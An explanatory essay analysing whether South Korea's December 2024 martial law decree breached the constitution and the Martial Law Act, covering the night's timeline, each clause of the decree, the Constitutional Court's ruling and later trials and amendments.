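# Real-time signs that South Korea's December 2024 martial law decree was unconstitutional

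## What happened on 3 December 2024, and what does Korean law allow under martial law?

On the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, declared martial law on television. Under martial law, the armed forces take over some civilian government functions. About an hour later, the army chief of staff, General Park An-su, issued a six-clause decree that banned the activities of the National Assembly, the single-chamber parliament, and put all media under military control. Soldiers broke into the parliament building, but enough members were already inside to vote to end martial law, and it was over by 4:30 a.m. Four months later, the Constitutional Court, which decides impeachments, removed Yoon from office by a vote of 8 to 0.

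The decree fits on one page, and the constitution it had to respect is public. A clerk told to type the decree that night, a newsreader told to read it out, or an AI assistant given either job could in principle have compared the two texts. Their findings would have depended on exactly what the general ordered, when he ordered it, and what Korean law allows a general to order.

### The night, minute by minute

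The closest accounts are *Overcoming Emergency Martial Law and Restoring Democracy in the Republic of Korea* by Kim (2025), the Assembly's chief administrator, and two by Korean academics who wrote within weeks of the event, *2024 Martial Law in South Korea* (Yun, 2024) and *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024). All three agree on the order of events and mostly agree on the times to the minute.

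| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22:23 to 22:28 | Yoon declares martial law in a televised address | Accounts differ (see below) |
| 23:00 | Hour from which the decree claims to apply | Text of the decree |
| About 23:25 | Park becomes martial law commander; the decree comes out right afterwards | Won |
| 23:48 | Military helicopters land troops in the Assembly grounds | Yun |
| 23:57 | The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, tells the nation that the Assembly will respond by constitutional procedure | Kim |
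| 00:34 | Soldiers break windows and start to enter the main building | Kim, Yun |
| 00:41 | Some of them reach the hall that leads to the chamber | Kim |
| 00:47 | The plenary session opens | Yun |
| 01:01 | All 190 members present, out of 300, vote to demand the lifting of martial law | Kim, Won |
| 04:27 | Yoon announces on television that he will lift it | Yun, Won |
| 04:30 | The State Council, South Korea's cabinet, adopts the lifting | Won |

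More than 1,800 police officers, by Kim's count, had sealed the National Assembly compound, and the Speaker and many other members climbed the outer fence to get in. Staff piled up barricades and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. Television and YouTube carried all of this live, as Won points out, so the public knew about the blockade and the soldiers' break-in as they happened.

Past martial law gave Koreans reason to move fast. In October 1972, President Park Chung-hee used it to dissolve the National Assembly and replace the constitution with one that gave him nearly unlimited power. Won dates the country's last period of martial law before 2024 from October 1979, after Park's assassination, to January 1981. During that period, General Chun Doo-hwan seized power, and his crackdown on an uprising in the city of Gwangju killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands.

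Sources differ by five minutes on when Yoon declared martial law, though the difference does not affect any legal question. The Korea Times' *How Yoon Suk Yeol’s martial law unfolded* (2025), a reconstruction from the indictment and investigation records, gives 22:23, as does Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law*. Kim, Yun and Won all give 22:28. Most likely, the speech began at 22:23 and Yoon spoke the sentence proclaiming martial law at 22:28.

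The time of the decree's release matters more, because the decree was written to take effect at 23:00. Won's account puts the release just after 23:25. The national news agency's copy, Yonhap's *[Full Statement] Martial Law Command Proclamation (No. 1)* (2024), is timestamped 23:34. The decree therefore became public between those times, probably nearer the first, so it purported to bind the whole country for 25 to 34 minutes before the public could read it. If Won has the sequence right, it also purported to take effect before Park became commander.

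The time Yoon lifted martial law is easier to establish. Umeda's *FALQs*, a Law Library of Congress guide, gives it as 2:30 a.m., but that must be a mistake, since he did not go back on air until 4:27.

### The declaration and the decree

News reports often use "martial law" for two separate acts. One was the declaration, which the president made on television. He accused the Assembly of paralysing the government and the courts through impeachments and budget cuts, spoke of anti-state forces in league with North Korea, and proclaimed extraordinary martial law. This is the stronger of the two kinds in Korean law, and many English reports call it "emergency martial law".

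The decree, formally Martial Law Command Proclamation No. 1, contains all the prohibitions. It went out in the name of Park, the martial law commander, the officer who runs martial law under the president. It was the command's first order and its only one, as CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, notes.

Different people signed the declaration and the decree, but President Yoon had authority over both. A martial law commander normally works under the defence minister, but when martial law covers the whole country he reports directly to the president, according to The Korea Times' *Martial law command announces decree banning political activities* (2024). Investigators later established a closer link between Yoon and the decree. According to The Korea Times' reconstruction, the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, drafted the declaration, the address and the decree in advance as separate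 documents, and Yoon reviewed them and had a night-time curfew removed. Nobody outside their circle could have known this on the night.

The Constitutional Court also treated the declaration and the decree as separate acts. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (Hong, 2025), by a judge who translated the ruling into English, lists them as two of the five actions that the court examined one by one.

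The distinction is useful to anyone trying to judge the decree quickly. Judging whether South Korea faced an emergency grave enough to justify the declaration takes knowledge of the country, while whether a commander may issue the decree's orders depends mostly on the wording of two documents. Even if a president lawfully declared martial law during a real invasion, his commander could still issue a decree that broke the constitution.

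### What the decree ordered

A short preamble gives the decree's purpose, which is to protect liberal democracy and public safety from "anti-state forces" at work inside the country, and extends it to the whole of South Korea. Six numbered clauses follow. In substance, going by the Reuters translation in RNZ's *Full text of South Korea's martial law decree* (2024), they are these:

1. No political activity of any kind. The clause names the National Assembly, local councils, parties, political associations, rallies and demonstrations.
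2. No act that denies the liberal democratic system or tries to overthrow it, and no fake news, manipulation of public opinion or false propaganda.
3. The Martial Law Command controls all media and all publications.
4. No strikes, stoppages or rallies that stir up social disorder.
5. Trainee doctors and all other medical staff who are on strike or have left their posts must be back at work within 48 hours, or face punishment under martial law.
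6. The authorities will try to keep inconvenience to ordinary citizens to a minimum, "anti-state forces" and other subversives excepted.

An unnumbered notice after the clauses warns that, under the Martial Law Act, the authorities may arrest, detain and search violators without a warrant (Article 9) and that violators will face punishment (Article 14). Park's name and rank follow the notice.

Clause 5 looks out of place among the others, and it came from a domestic dispute over medical school admissions. Yoon's government had abruptly raised the yearly intake of medical students from 3,000 to 5,000, and, as Won explains, many doctors in residency training had resigned in protest. The English translations say "punish", but the verb in the Korean text, *cheodan*, is a good deal harsher (Park, 2024, *Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo*).

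Clause 6 divides the population into ordinary citizens and subversives without forbidding anything, and the decree does not define "subversives."

### Article 77 of the constitution

South Korea's present constitution dates from 1987, the year of its return to democracy, and a single article governs martial law. Its five paragraphs, following the English text in Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), come to this:

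1. The president may proclaim martial law in war, armed conflict or a "similar national emergency", when military necessity or public order calls for the use of troops. An Act of parliament sets the conditions.
2. There are two types, extraordinary and precautionary.
3. Under extraordinary martial law the state may take "special measures" on certain subjects: the need for warrants; the freedoms of speech, press, assembly and association; and "the powers of the Executive and the Judiciary". Here too an Act sets the conditions.
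4. After proclaiming martial law the president must notify the National Assembly without delay.
5. If a majority of the Assembly's total membership requests an end to martial law, "the President shall comply".

A martial law decree can be checked against the third paragraph of Article 77, which names only seven subjects for "special measures". These measures depart from ordinary constitutional rules. For example, Article 12 normally requires a judge's warrant for an arrest, detention, seizure or search, and Article 21 protects speech, the press, assembly and association and prohibits censorship. Article 77 allows special measures only under extraordinary martial law, not under precautionary martial law.

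The fifth paragraph is the main check on the president, because the Assembly has no say before martial law is declared. Under the neighbouring Article 76, a president who issues emergency orders with the force of law must obtain the Assembly's approval afterwards, or the orders lapse. For martial law, the president only has to notify the Assembly, and it continues until he ends it or the Assembly requires him to. Ordinary business passes with a majority of those present, as long as half the members attend, but ending martial law requires votes from more than half of all members, which is 151 in a chamber of 300. At 01:01, 190 members voted to end it, 39 more than required.

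Kim told his audience that the vote "nullified" the declaration, but Korea's Supreme Court has held that martial law continues until the president lifts it, according to The Asia Business Daily. The court rejected an argument that martial law lapses by itself some time after the Assembly's request. On that reading, Yoon had a duty to lift martial law from 01:01, but it formally remained in place for another three and a half hours, during which the Speaker had to ask a second time. The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* describes a later draft amendment under which a declaration would lose effect at once if parliament voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. Parliament dropped the vote on the amendment after the conservative People Power Party, Yoon's former party, boycotted an earlier one.

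Two other constitutional provisions add steps before a declaration. Article 89 requires the State Council to deliberate on both declaring and ending martial law. Article 82 requires the president's legal acts, expressly including those concerning military affairs, to be in writing and countersigned by the prime minister and the ministers concerned.

### The Martial Law Act

The conditions that Article 77 leaves to statute are in the Martial Law Act of 1981. The version in force in December 2024 came from a complete rewrite in 2011, with small changes up to 2017. Parliament amended the Act again in July 2025, adding some of its most striking rules in response to that night. Reuters' *South Korea's parliament passes revision to rules governing martial law* (2025) reports that the amendment bans hindering members from entering the Assembly and bars soldiers and police from going in without the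 Speaker's approval. It also requires the government to give the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet meeting, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop*. None of these provisions existed when Park issued the decree, so it would be unfair to read the decree in light of them.

Article 2 defines two kinds of martial law. Both require war, armed conflict or a comparable national emergency. Precautionary martial law is for disorder that the civilian authorities cannot contain. Extraordinary martial law requires either fighting with an enemy or a breakdown of social order so extreme that the administration and the courts can hardly function. The article also repeats the constitution's requirement that the State Council deliberate before martial law is declared.

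**Article 4** repeats the duty to notify the Assembly without delay.

**Article 9** gives the commander the power to restrict people's rights, and the decree's closing notice cites it as authority. The Asia Business Daily's *What is the Effect of Declaring Martial Law?*, published on the night of the decree, quotes it at length. In an area under extraordinary martial law, the commander may take special measures on arrest, detention, seizure, search, residence, relocation, press, publication, assembly, association and collective action. The measures must meet a military need, and the commander must announce their content in advance. Article 9 also lets him requisition goods and, where operations leave no alternative, destroy private property.

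Article 9 of the Act lists residence, relocation and collective action (which covers strikes), none of which appear in Article 77(3) of the constitution. It omits the powers of the executive and the courts, which Article 77(3) includes and other articles of the Act cover. The commander takes charge of administration and of the running of the courts, though not of trials as such, and Article 10 sends thirteen categories of crime, from rebellion to currency offences, to military courts.

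**Article 13** protects members of the National Assembly from arrest or detention during martial law unless they are caught committing a crime. Article 44 of the constitution gives them weaker protection in peacetime. It applies only while the Assembly is in session, and the Assembly can lift it by consenting to an arrest. Article 13, as Won describes it, has only the one exception, so members have more protection from arrest under martial law than without it.

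**Article 14** contains the penalties. The decree cites it for punishing violators in the same sentence that cites Article 9 for arrests without a warrant. The power to impose a measure, however, has to come from Article 9, which lists the permitted subjects and sets two conditions.

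## Could martial law suspend the National Assembly and the political parties?

Neither the constitution nor the Martial Law Act allowed a martial law commander to suspend the National Assembly. Clause 1 of the decree did so, and it also covered local councils, political parties, associations, rallies and demonstrations. A commander had some power over associations and rallies, so the clause combined orders that no commander could give with orders that might have been lawful in a real war.

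A journal supplement reproduces Park's decree in Korean beside a translation. The Korean leaves little room for a mild reading, since the list of bans in clause 1 ends with *ilche-ui jeongchi hwaldong*, "all political activity". Most translations refer to the Assembly's "activities", while Asia Business Daily's *[Full Text] Martial Law Command Proclamation* (2024) uses "operations". Either word covers debates, committee hearings, legislation and votes. The clause has no exceptions and no end date.

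### The branch missing from the list

Article 77(3) of the constitution lists the powers of the executive and the judiciary among the subjects for special measures, but not those of the legislature. The constitution treats the three as separate branches, giving legislative power to the National Assembly (Article 40), executive power to the branch under the president (Article 66) and judicial power to the courts (Article 101). Within weeks of the decree, Won concluded that clause 1 "clearly falls outside" the powers that the constitution and the statute give under martial law.

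This argument relies on what Article 77(3) leaves out, so it depends on the list being complete. Some legal lists only give examples, but this one has no "such as" or "and the like", and each subject on it is an exception to a rule elsewhere in the constitution. If a commander could add subjects, the list would not limit his powers.

One point against the strict reading is that Article 9 of the Martial Law Act went beyond the constitution's list by covering residence and relocation, so parliament had apparently not always treated the list as closed. Parliament did treat it as closed in July 2025, when it deleted the freedom of residence and movement from the commander's powers because the constitution did not list it, The Asia Business Daily reported. But even if an Act could add subjects to the list, clause 1 would still have needed an Act that added the National Assembly, and Article 9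 did not mention it.

Two words in the English translations could mislead readers who rely on them. The Asia Business Daily translates the end of the list as the authority of "the government or courts", and in American usage "the government" includes Congress. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation has "the Executive", which is also its title for Chapter IV of the constitution, on the president, the cabinet and the ministries. The National Assembly has a separate chapter, Chapter III. The second word is "assembly". Korean uses *jiphoe* for a gathering of people and *Gukhoe* for the parliament, and clause 1 uses both, so power over the freedom of assembly does not include power over the National Assembly.

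Nothing else in the constitution authorized the ban. The president can address the Assembly, grant amnesties, request an extraordinary session under Article 47 and return a bill under Article 53. Park Chung-hee dissolved the Assembly under martial law in 1972, but the 1987 constitution gives the president no power to dissolve or suspend it, so Yoon could not delegate that power to a general.

### The vote that ends martial law

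Even if the list were open, clause 1 would conflict with the Assembly's right under Article 77(5) to request an end to martial law. Members cannot make that request without meeting and voting, and clause 1 forbade both. If everyone had obeyed the decree, the only body that could force the president to end martial law would not have met, and he could have kept it in place for as long as he liked.

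This argument holds up against most replies better than the argument from the list does, because it rests on words that are in the constitution. It also holds whether or not South Korea faced an emergency. If North Korea had invaded, a president could have declared extraordinary martial law, and a commander could have restricted the press and cleared the streets. But the Assembly would still have had to be free to meet, since Article 77(5) makes no exception for war. The Assembly would also have had more to do in a war, because Article 60 requires its consent to a declaration of war and to the stationing of foreign forces in the country.

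The ban contained no stated exception allowing members to meet for the vote on lifting martial law. Members on their way to the building had only the published text to go by, along with its closing notice, which threatened arrest without a warrant. Even with an unwritten exception for that one vote, the ban would still have stopped the Assembly from passing laws, settling the budget or impeaching officials. The Assembly impeached Yoon himself eleven days later.

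Yun wrote three days after the decree that nobody should restrict the Assembly's activities even during martial law, and thought it obvious that Yoon wanted to prevent the vote. Establishing Yoon's motive takes evidence from inside his circle, but anyone with the two texts could check the legal point. Kim Woong, a former prosecutor and former lawmaker from Yoon's own party, made that point on 4 December in remarks that mention people "currently blocking" lawmakers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Woong*.

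### Members' protection from arrest

Article 13 of the Martial Law Act, which protects members of the National Assembly from arrest, is hard to reconcile with clause 1 of the decree. Parliament would have had little reason to protect members under martial law if it had expected a commander to suspend the Assembly. The decree's drafters are unlikely to have missed the protection as a recent addition, since it already appears in the list of article headings in KLRI (1987), the Korea Legislation Research Institute's entry for an older version of the Act.

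The protection from arrest could fail because it has one exception, for members caught committing a crime. If clause 1 made it an offence to take part in the Assembly's work, all 190 members who voted at 01:01 were committing that offence on live television, and a soldier could have claimed to be catching them in the act. Won describes a list of 15 people to be arrested, including the Speaker and the leaders of the two main parties, and reports that the decree's ban on political activity was to be the justification.

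The reasoning is circular, because attending a session is a crime only if the ban on sessions is valid, and the ban had no legal basis. Still, Article 13 is a weaker argument against clause 1 than Article 77, because it limits whom the authorities may arrest and would not by itself stop a commander from locking the building.

### Parties and local councils

Political parties are a harder case than the Assembly. Association is on the list in Article 77(3), and a party is an association, so a defender of the decree could argue that martial law can suspend parties.

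The constitution, however, treats parties separately from other associations, whose freedom comes from Article 21, among the rights of citizens. Article 8, in the opening chapter, guarantees a multiparty system and puts parties under the protection of the state. It also requires the government, if it wants a party dissolved, to bring a case in the Constitutional Court on the ground that the party's aims or activities are contrary to the "fundamental democratic order". The State Council must deliberate first, under Article 89, and at least six justices must agree to the dissolution, under Article 113. A martial law commander has no part in this process. Clause 1 banned the activities of every party, including Yoon's own People Power Party, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing.

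I think clause 1's ban on party activity was also a clear breach, even though it suspended the parties rather than dissolving them. Article 8 has no rule about temporary restrictions, and a commander who called off a party rally close to a front line would probably have been within his powers. But clause 1 covered everything that every party did, nationwide and indefinitely, and a guarantee of several parties means little if none of them may act. This conclusion takes some judgement about how far a restriction can go, whereas reading Article 77 is enough to show that the ban on the Assembly was a breach.

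The argument from Article 77(5) does not help local councils, because they have no say in ending martial law. They are not on the list in Article 77(3), where the closest entry is "the powers of the Executive". A commander takes charge of administration under extraordinary martial law, so he might claim authority over city halls. But an elected council is not an administrative office, and Article 118, in the constitution's separate chapter on local self-government, requires local governments to have councils. The Constitutional Court later counted local autonomy among the principles that the decree infringed, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025).

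### What a commander could restrict

The ban on rallies, demonstrations and political associations is the part of clause 1 with a real legal basis. The constitution allows martial law to restrict freedom of assembly and association, and so does Article 9 of the Act.

| What clause 1 banned | On the list in Article 77(3)? | Legal cover for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Activities of the National Assembly | No | None, and Article 77(5) depends on the Assembly being able to vote |
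| Activities of local councils | No | None, unless a council counts as part of the executive |
| Activities of political parties | Only as associations | Weak, given the separate protection in Article 8 |
| Political associations | Yes | Some, if the conditions in Article 9 hold |
| Rallies and demonstrations | Yes | Some, if the conditions in Article 9 hold |
| All other political activity | Only where it is speech, press, assembly or association | Partial |

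The catch-all in the last row is broad. Article 26, for example, gives citizens the right to petition any public agency in writing. A petition against martial law is political activity in the ordinary sense, but the right to petition is not on the list.

Even where the subject is on the list, the commander must meet Article 9's two conditions, military need and advance notice. The decree's preamble refers to "anti-state forces" in the country, but it does not mention any military operation that a demonstration in Busan, for example, would disrupt. The decree also gave a start time that had already passed when the public first saw it. A careful reader could have noticed both problems that night. They are weaker signs than the ban on the Assembly, because no change of date or circumstances would have given the commander power over the Assembly, whereas he might have had military reasons that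 he did not publish, and he could have fixed the timing by moving the start to midnight.

### What the Constitutional Court held

The court held Yoon responsible for the decree's contents, although General Park had signed it. Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* gives the ruling as the court read it out on 4 April 2025. The court held that Yoon's ban on the activities of the National Assembly, local councils and parties violated the provision that lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, the provisions on the party system, and the principles of representative democracy and the separation of powers.

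The court began with the Assembly's right to end martial law. The part of its spoken ruling on the Assembly does not explicitly include Won's central argument against clause 1, which is that the list in Article 77(3) omits the Assembly. The reference to the separation of powers comes closest. Both arguments lead to the same conclusion, but anyone citing the court for one of them should rely on the point that clause 1 disabled the Assembly's vote to end martial law.

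The court also ruled against the part of clause 1 that had some legal basis. It found that the decree did not meet the constitution's and the Martial Law Act's requirements for restricting basic rights under extraordinary martial law, and that it infringed citizens' political rights. Won's summary of the full 114-page decision also lists freedom of assembly among the rights violated. None of the eight justices dissented on the merits.

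### "Only a warning"

At his trial, Yoon argued that he had declared martial law as a warning, or as an appeal to the public about the opposition's conduct. By that argument, clause 1's ban on the Assembly would be symbolic, and nobody would have meant to enforce it. A narrower argument would be that the ban applied only to subversives who used politics as a cover, and not to ordinary parliamentary business.

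The decree's wording doesn't support the narrower reading, that clause 1 applies only to subversion. Clause 1 bans "all" political activity and names the Assembly without qualification. Clause 2 already prohibits attempts to overthrow the liberal democratic system, so clause 1 would add almost nothing if it too covered only subversion. The drafters also distinguished subversives from ordinary citizens in clause 6, where they promised to spare ordinary citizens inconvenience, but they made no such distinction in clause 1.

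Article 9 allows special measures only where there is a military need for them, and an order that nobody intends to carry out cannot meet such a need. If the ban was symbolic, as Yoon claimed, the commander had no power to issue it, even on subjects the law allows him to regulate. The court rejected the idea that the declaration as a whole could serve as a warning. Hong reports that, in the court's view, no "warning" or "appeal" form of martial law exists.

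Events at the Assembly gates also count against a symbolic reading. The court found that Yoon had the commander tell the national police chief what was in the decree and phoned the chief six times himself, and that the chief ordered a complete blockade. Police then kept out members trying to reach the vote, as 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 국회사무총장 "국회의장 '국회경비 지휘권' 명확화* recounts. General Park denies that he asked for more police in order to shut the Assembly, according to 한겨레21's *‘경찰 증원’ 요청이 ‘국회 차단’ 아니었다는 계엄사령관* (2026), a magazine report sharply critical of him. His denial concerns his own intentions and does not change what the police did once their chief knew what was in the decree.

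The Assembly met and voted despite the ban, but that did not make the ban lawful or harmless. The court attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A typist or newsreader with the decree in hand at 23:30 could not have known how the night would end or what the president privately meant by it. They could read that it banned all the Assembly's activities and that anyone who disobeyed could be arrested.

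### The 2025 amendment

The Martial Law Act now expressly bars "any attempt" to obstruct lawmakers from entering the National Assembly, according to the BBC's *South Korea revises martial law rules after political crisis* (2025). Kwon Hyangyeop of the Democratic Party introduced a bill on 19 December 2024, and the Assembly passed a committee's version of it on 3 July 2025. President Lee Jae-myung, elected after Yoon's removal, promulgated it on 22 July, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025).

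The Asia Business Daily reports that the protection also extends to the Assembly's staff and prohibits interference with meetings. It guarantees that members in detention can attend the plenary session for a vote on lifting martial law. This addresses the problem with Article 13, because a member whom soldiers arrest on some pretext can still cast that vote. A commander who issued clause 1 today would be contradicting the wording of the Martial Law Act as well as the constitution.

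I don't think the amendment implies that blocking members was legal before it passed. The constitution has let the Assembly vote to end martial law since 1987, and members cannot vote if they are kept out of the chamber. The amendment gave the Act an explicit rule against blocking members, which police officers at the gates can apply more easily than a rule they have to infer from Article 77(5).

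The amendment changes much less about how martial law begins. *12·3 내란 이후 2년, 국회는 무엇을 바꿨나* (강, 2026), a review published on the eve of the second anniversary, finds that parliament concentrated on making the declaration more transparent and on securing its own power to end martial law. Parliament did not adopt proposals to make the president get the consent of the Assembly or the State Council first.

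Control of the Assembly's gates is also unsettled. The guard unit still belongs to the national police, which shut members out. 김 reports that at a parliamentary audit on 30 October 2026, the Assembly's secretary general, Ko Yong-jin, promised to seriously consider clarifying the Speaker's command over the unit. Bills to transfer command or create a separate guard already exist, but Ko told the committee there was little active discussion of them.

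## Could martial law put all news media under military control?

Clause 2, on "fake news" and propaganda, and clause 3, on military control of the media, were probably unlawful too. This is harder to show than for clause 1, because Korean law lets a martial law commander restrict the press but not suspend parliament.

### A power the law does grant

Article 77(3) of the constitution and Article 9 of the Martial Law Act both list the press among the subjects that martial law may restrict. Newstapa's *S. Korean Martial Law, A Gag Order to its People* (2024), an investigative report that calls the night's events a coup, still gives Article 9 as the legal basis for the decree's media controls. Park Jong-hyun, president of the Journalists Association of Korea, told Newstapa that this part of the Act should be repealed or at least changed, which suggests that he also thinks it gives commanders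 power over the press.

South Korea's constitution allows more restriction of the press under martial law than the laws of some other countries do. According to a Newstapa survey, the five US state constitutions that provide for martial law do not let anyone restrict free expression under it, and Germany keeps press freedom in force even during an invasion. An American used to the First Amendment might therefore see military control of every newspaper as the worst thing in the decree, but someone who rejected clause 3 simply because it restricted the press would have been applying another country's law.

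If North Korean troops had crossed the border, the commander might have forbidden news outlets in two provinces to publish the positions of army units for a week. That order would have concerned a subject on the list and served a clear military purpose, and editors would have known what to leave out. In a real war, then, a commander could lawfully have issued some version of clause 3, but no version of the ban on the National Assembly.

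### What the decree left out

Article 9 requires a military need that justifies the particular measure. Fighting near a town can justify keeping a battalion's position out of the papers, but it is hard to see how it could justify control of a fashion magazine or a school textbook, which are also publications. Even if the commander had a military reason he could not make public, it would have concerned particular information, and clause 3 did not specify any kind of information.

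The clause also had no limits of place or time, so a weekly paper on the southern island of Jeju came under the same open-ended order as a television station in Seoul. In ordinary times, Article 37 of the constitution lets an Act restrict a freedom only as far as security, public order or public welfare requires, and never in its essential aspect. Lawyers could argue about how much of Article 37 applies under martial law, since Article 77 makes exceptions to the ordinary rules. If any of it does, clause 3 is hard to defend, because a press that publishes only what an army allows has lost the essential part of its freedom.

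Clause 2 has a different defect: nobody could tell what it prohibited. The decree did not define "fake news" or the manipulation of public opinion, and it did not require that a speaker know a statement was false or that the statement cause harm. True statements can also sway public opinion. If a newsreader had correctly explained at 23:40 that the Assembly could end martial law by a majority vote, an officer who believed that "anti-state forces" controlled the Assembly might have called it manipulation and ordered an arrest.

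Enemy disinformation is a real danger in wartime, and no commander can list every false story in advance. But a commander could still limit the ban in clause 2 to statements that the speaker knows to be false and that put a military operation at risk. Clauses 2 and 3 together let the Martial Law Command decide what was false, even in stories about its own soldiers.

Anyone who read the decree that night could see all of these omissions. But readers had to judge how broad was too broad, and a cautious reader might have left that to a court.

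### The ban on censorship

Article 21 of the constitution offers a firmer objection, because its second paragraph prohibits licensing and censorship of speech and the press, with no exception for emergencies. *12·3 비상계엄 사태로 표출된 헌법적 쟁점에 대한 연구*, a law review article by Park Jin-woo of Gachon University, concludes that this prohibition is absolute, so a decree that introduces censorship is unconstitutional even if the president declared martial law lawfully.

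The wording of Article 77(3) gives this reading some support. It names the specific safeguard on arrests and searches that martial law may set aside, "the necessity for warrants" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, but mentions only freedom of the press in general. The drafters could have named the ban on censorship too if they had wanted martial law to lift it.

Armies usually censor the press under martial law, but Article 77(3) would still give a commander some power over the press under Park Jin-woo's reading, which excludes censorship. Censorship in the strict sense means that officials examine material before publication and stop what they disapprove of. A commander could still keep reporters out of a combat zone, or make it an offence to publish troop movements and prosecute offenders afterwards. However, a lawyer could reasonably answer that an emergency clause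 should override all of Article 21.

Clause 3 also uses the word "control", not "censorship". The army's own manual makes it unlikely that this meant only a daily briefing and a request for restraint, though a defender might say that it could have.

### What the army meant by control

The Martial Law Reference Book is a guide of about 300 pages that the martial law division of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff prepares for officers. Newstapa obtained the 2023 edition, which the military restricts to internal use. Under the guide's plan, the martial law command's press department sets up a censorship team of serving soldiers and officials from the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator. Separate units handle print, broadcasting, news agencies, foreign media, book publishing, performances, exhibitions, music and the internet. The team reviews film scripts and song lyrics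 before release, but monitors blogs, personal social media posts and YouTube videos only after they are posted.

Censors are advised to take particular care with the culture and sports pages, where they might not expect to find anything to censor, and not to let a reporter with a deadline hurry them. If reporters complain to civilian censors, soldiers can take over. Censors may delete or rewrite any part of an article that breaks the guidelines, and an outlet that keeps breaking them faces punishment for violating the decree. Foreign correspondents who break the guidelines more than once can lose their visas.

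The manual bans the media from reporting 36 kinds of story. Some bans have an obvious military purpose, such as the one on reporting failed operations. Others protect the reputation of the army or the government, such as those on stories about soldiers who illegally sell military supplies, stories about incompetent commanders, and anything "attacking government policies". The manual also requires the media to give prominent and exaggerated coverage to the army's successes and good deeds.

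The book is good evidence of what "control" meant to officers in General Park's position, and it describes censorship in the strict sense. But it is a standing guide for any period of martial law, so it does not prove what he would have done with clause 3. Outsiders could not have used it on the night of the decree, because Newstapa did not publish its findings until 20 December.

Outsiders could still draw on the country's history. According to Newstapa, during the martial law of 1979 to 1981, military censors reviewed 1.08 million news articles in 15 months, about 2,400 a day, and deleted 29,000, or less than 3%. Their control went beyond deletions, since the authorities also issued daily guidelines that could dictate a story's headline, its length and even which quotation to use. News organisations dismissed 899 journalists who would not comply, 318 of them in broadcasting.

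The best-known consequence was the news blackout over Gwangju. In May 1980 most South Koreans did not know what the army was doing there, and the belief that supporters of North Korea had started a riot persisted until a parliamentary inquiry in 1988. The military also censored the foreign press. A draft by a correspondent for the American news agency UPI, dated 19 August 1980, carries the censors' stamp and their marks for words to cut or change. This happened before the 1987 constitution, so it shows what an army can do with control of the press but is not a precedent for what the present constitution allows.

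### The order to cut off power and water

In December 2024, the plans for some news organisations went beyond censorship. According to Newstapa, Yoon met the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, three hours before the declaration and told him to take control of media organisations such as the public broadcaster MBC. Yoon also gave a written timetable to Lee Sang-min, the minister of the interior and safety. The Asia Business Daily's *"Media Power and Water Cutoff" Former Minister Lee Sangmin Sentenced* reports the Seoul High Court's finding that the document listed the National Assembly at 22:00, the headquarters of the opposition Democratic Party and the National Election Commission at 23:00, and media companies at midnight, with a note about the fire service and cutting off electricity and water.

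Lee then telephoned the head of the fire service. He named a news outlet, said police would move in at midnight, and told the fire chief to cooperate if they asked for help. Nobody cut off any of the outlets, though the plan covered at least five, according to JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison*, which describes them as critical of the government.

JURIST attributes this to the early end of martial law, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the plan was for midnight and the Assembly did not vote until 01:01. According to the High Court, the declaration came later than planned, the Assembly voted sooner than expected, and the fire service's two most senior officials recognised that the instruction was illegal and passed it on in vague, indirect terms. They recognised this within about an hour, with only a telephone call to go on.

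In February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Lee to seven years in prison for taking part in an insurrection and for lying about his actions during Yoon's impeachment trial. The Standard reports in *Former South Korean interior minister jailed for 7 years* that the trial judge reasoned that physical force against critical media weakens public opposition and so helps an insurrection succeed. Lee had argued that he was following lawful directives and knew of no unconstitutional plan.

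The High Court found Lee's sentence too lenient and raised it to nine years on 12 May 2026, but upheld his acquittal on an abuse of power charge. It accepted that there was no evidence Lee had plotted before the declaration and that he had not led the planning of the cuts. Lee and the special prosecutor both appealed to the Supreme Court on 18 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nine-Year Sentence in Second Trial for 'Martial Law Involvement'*.

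That appeal was apparently still pending on 19 November 2026, when the Supreme Court held for the first time that the martial law was an insurrection. The ruling came in the case of former prime minister Han Duck-soo, whose 15-year sentence the court overturned and sent back for review (The Korea Times, *Top court overturns 15-year prison term for ex-PM Han over martial law*, 2026). 홍 and 김 expected the ruling to carry considerable weight in Lee's case as well (*대법 "12·3 비상계엄은 내란" 첫 판단…"尹·이상민 재판에도 중요 기준"*, 2026).

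The High Court held that cutting off the outlets' electricity and water would have been illegal even under legitimate martial law, because it would endanger the people working inside and infringe press freedom. So a commander's power over the press has limits in any emergency, although the court was ruling on Lee's instruction and did not need to decide whether clause 3 was valid. Viewers could not have known about the instruction that night.

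### What the Constitutional Court said about the press

The Asia Business Daily's text of the ruling that the Constitutional Court read aloud lists three rights that the decree infringed: citizens' political rights, the right to collective action and the freedom of occupation. The list does not include press freedom. The right to collective action fits clause 4, on strikes, and the freedom of occupation fits the order to doctors in clause 5. None of the three fits clause 3, on the media, as closely.

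The justices were reading a summary of a much longer decision. They found generally that the decree did not meet the requirements for restricting basic rights, and they made no exception for the media clauses. That finding is enough to say that the court rejected the decree's press controls, including clause 3, but the spoken ruling does not support the more specific claim that the court condemned clause 3 as censorship under Article 21.

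### The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights

South Korea had also accepted limits on its emergency powers by treaty. It joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on civil liberties, in 1990, and Article 6 of the constitution gives such treaties the same effect as domestic law. Article 19 of the Covenant protects freedom of expression. Article 4 lets a state suspend some obligations, including this one, in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

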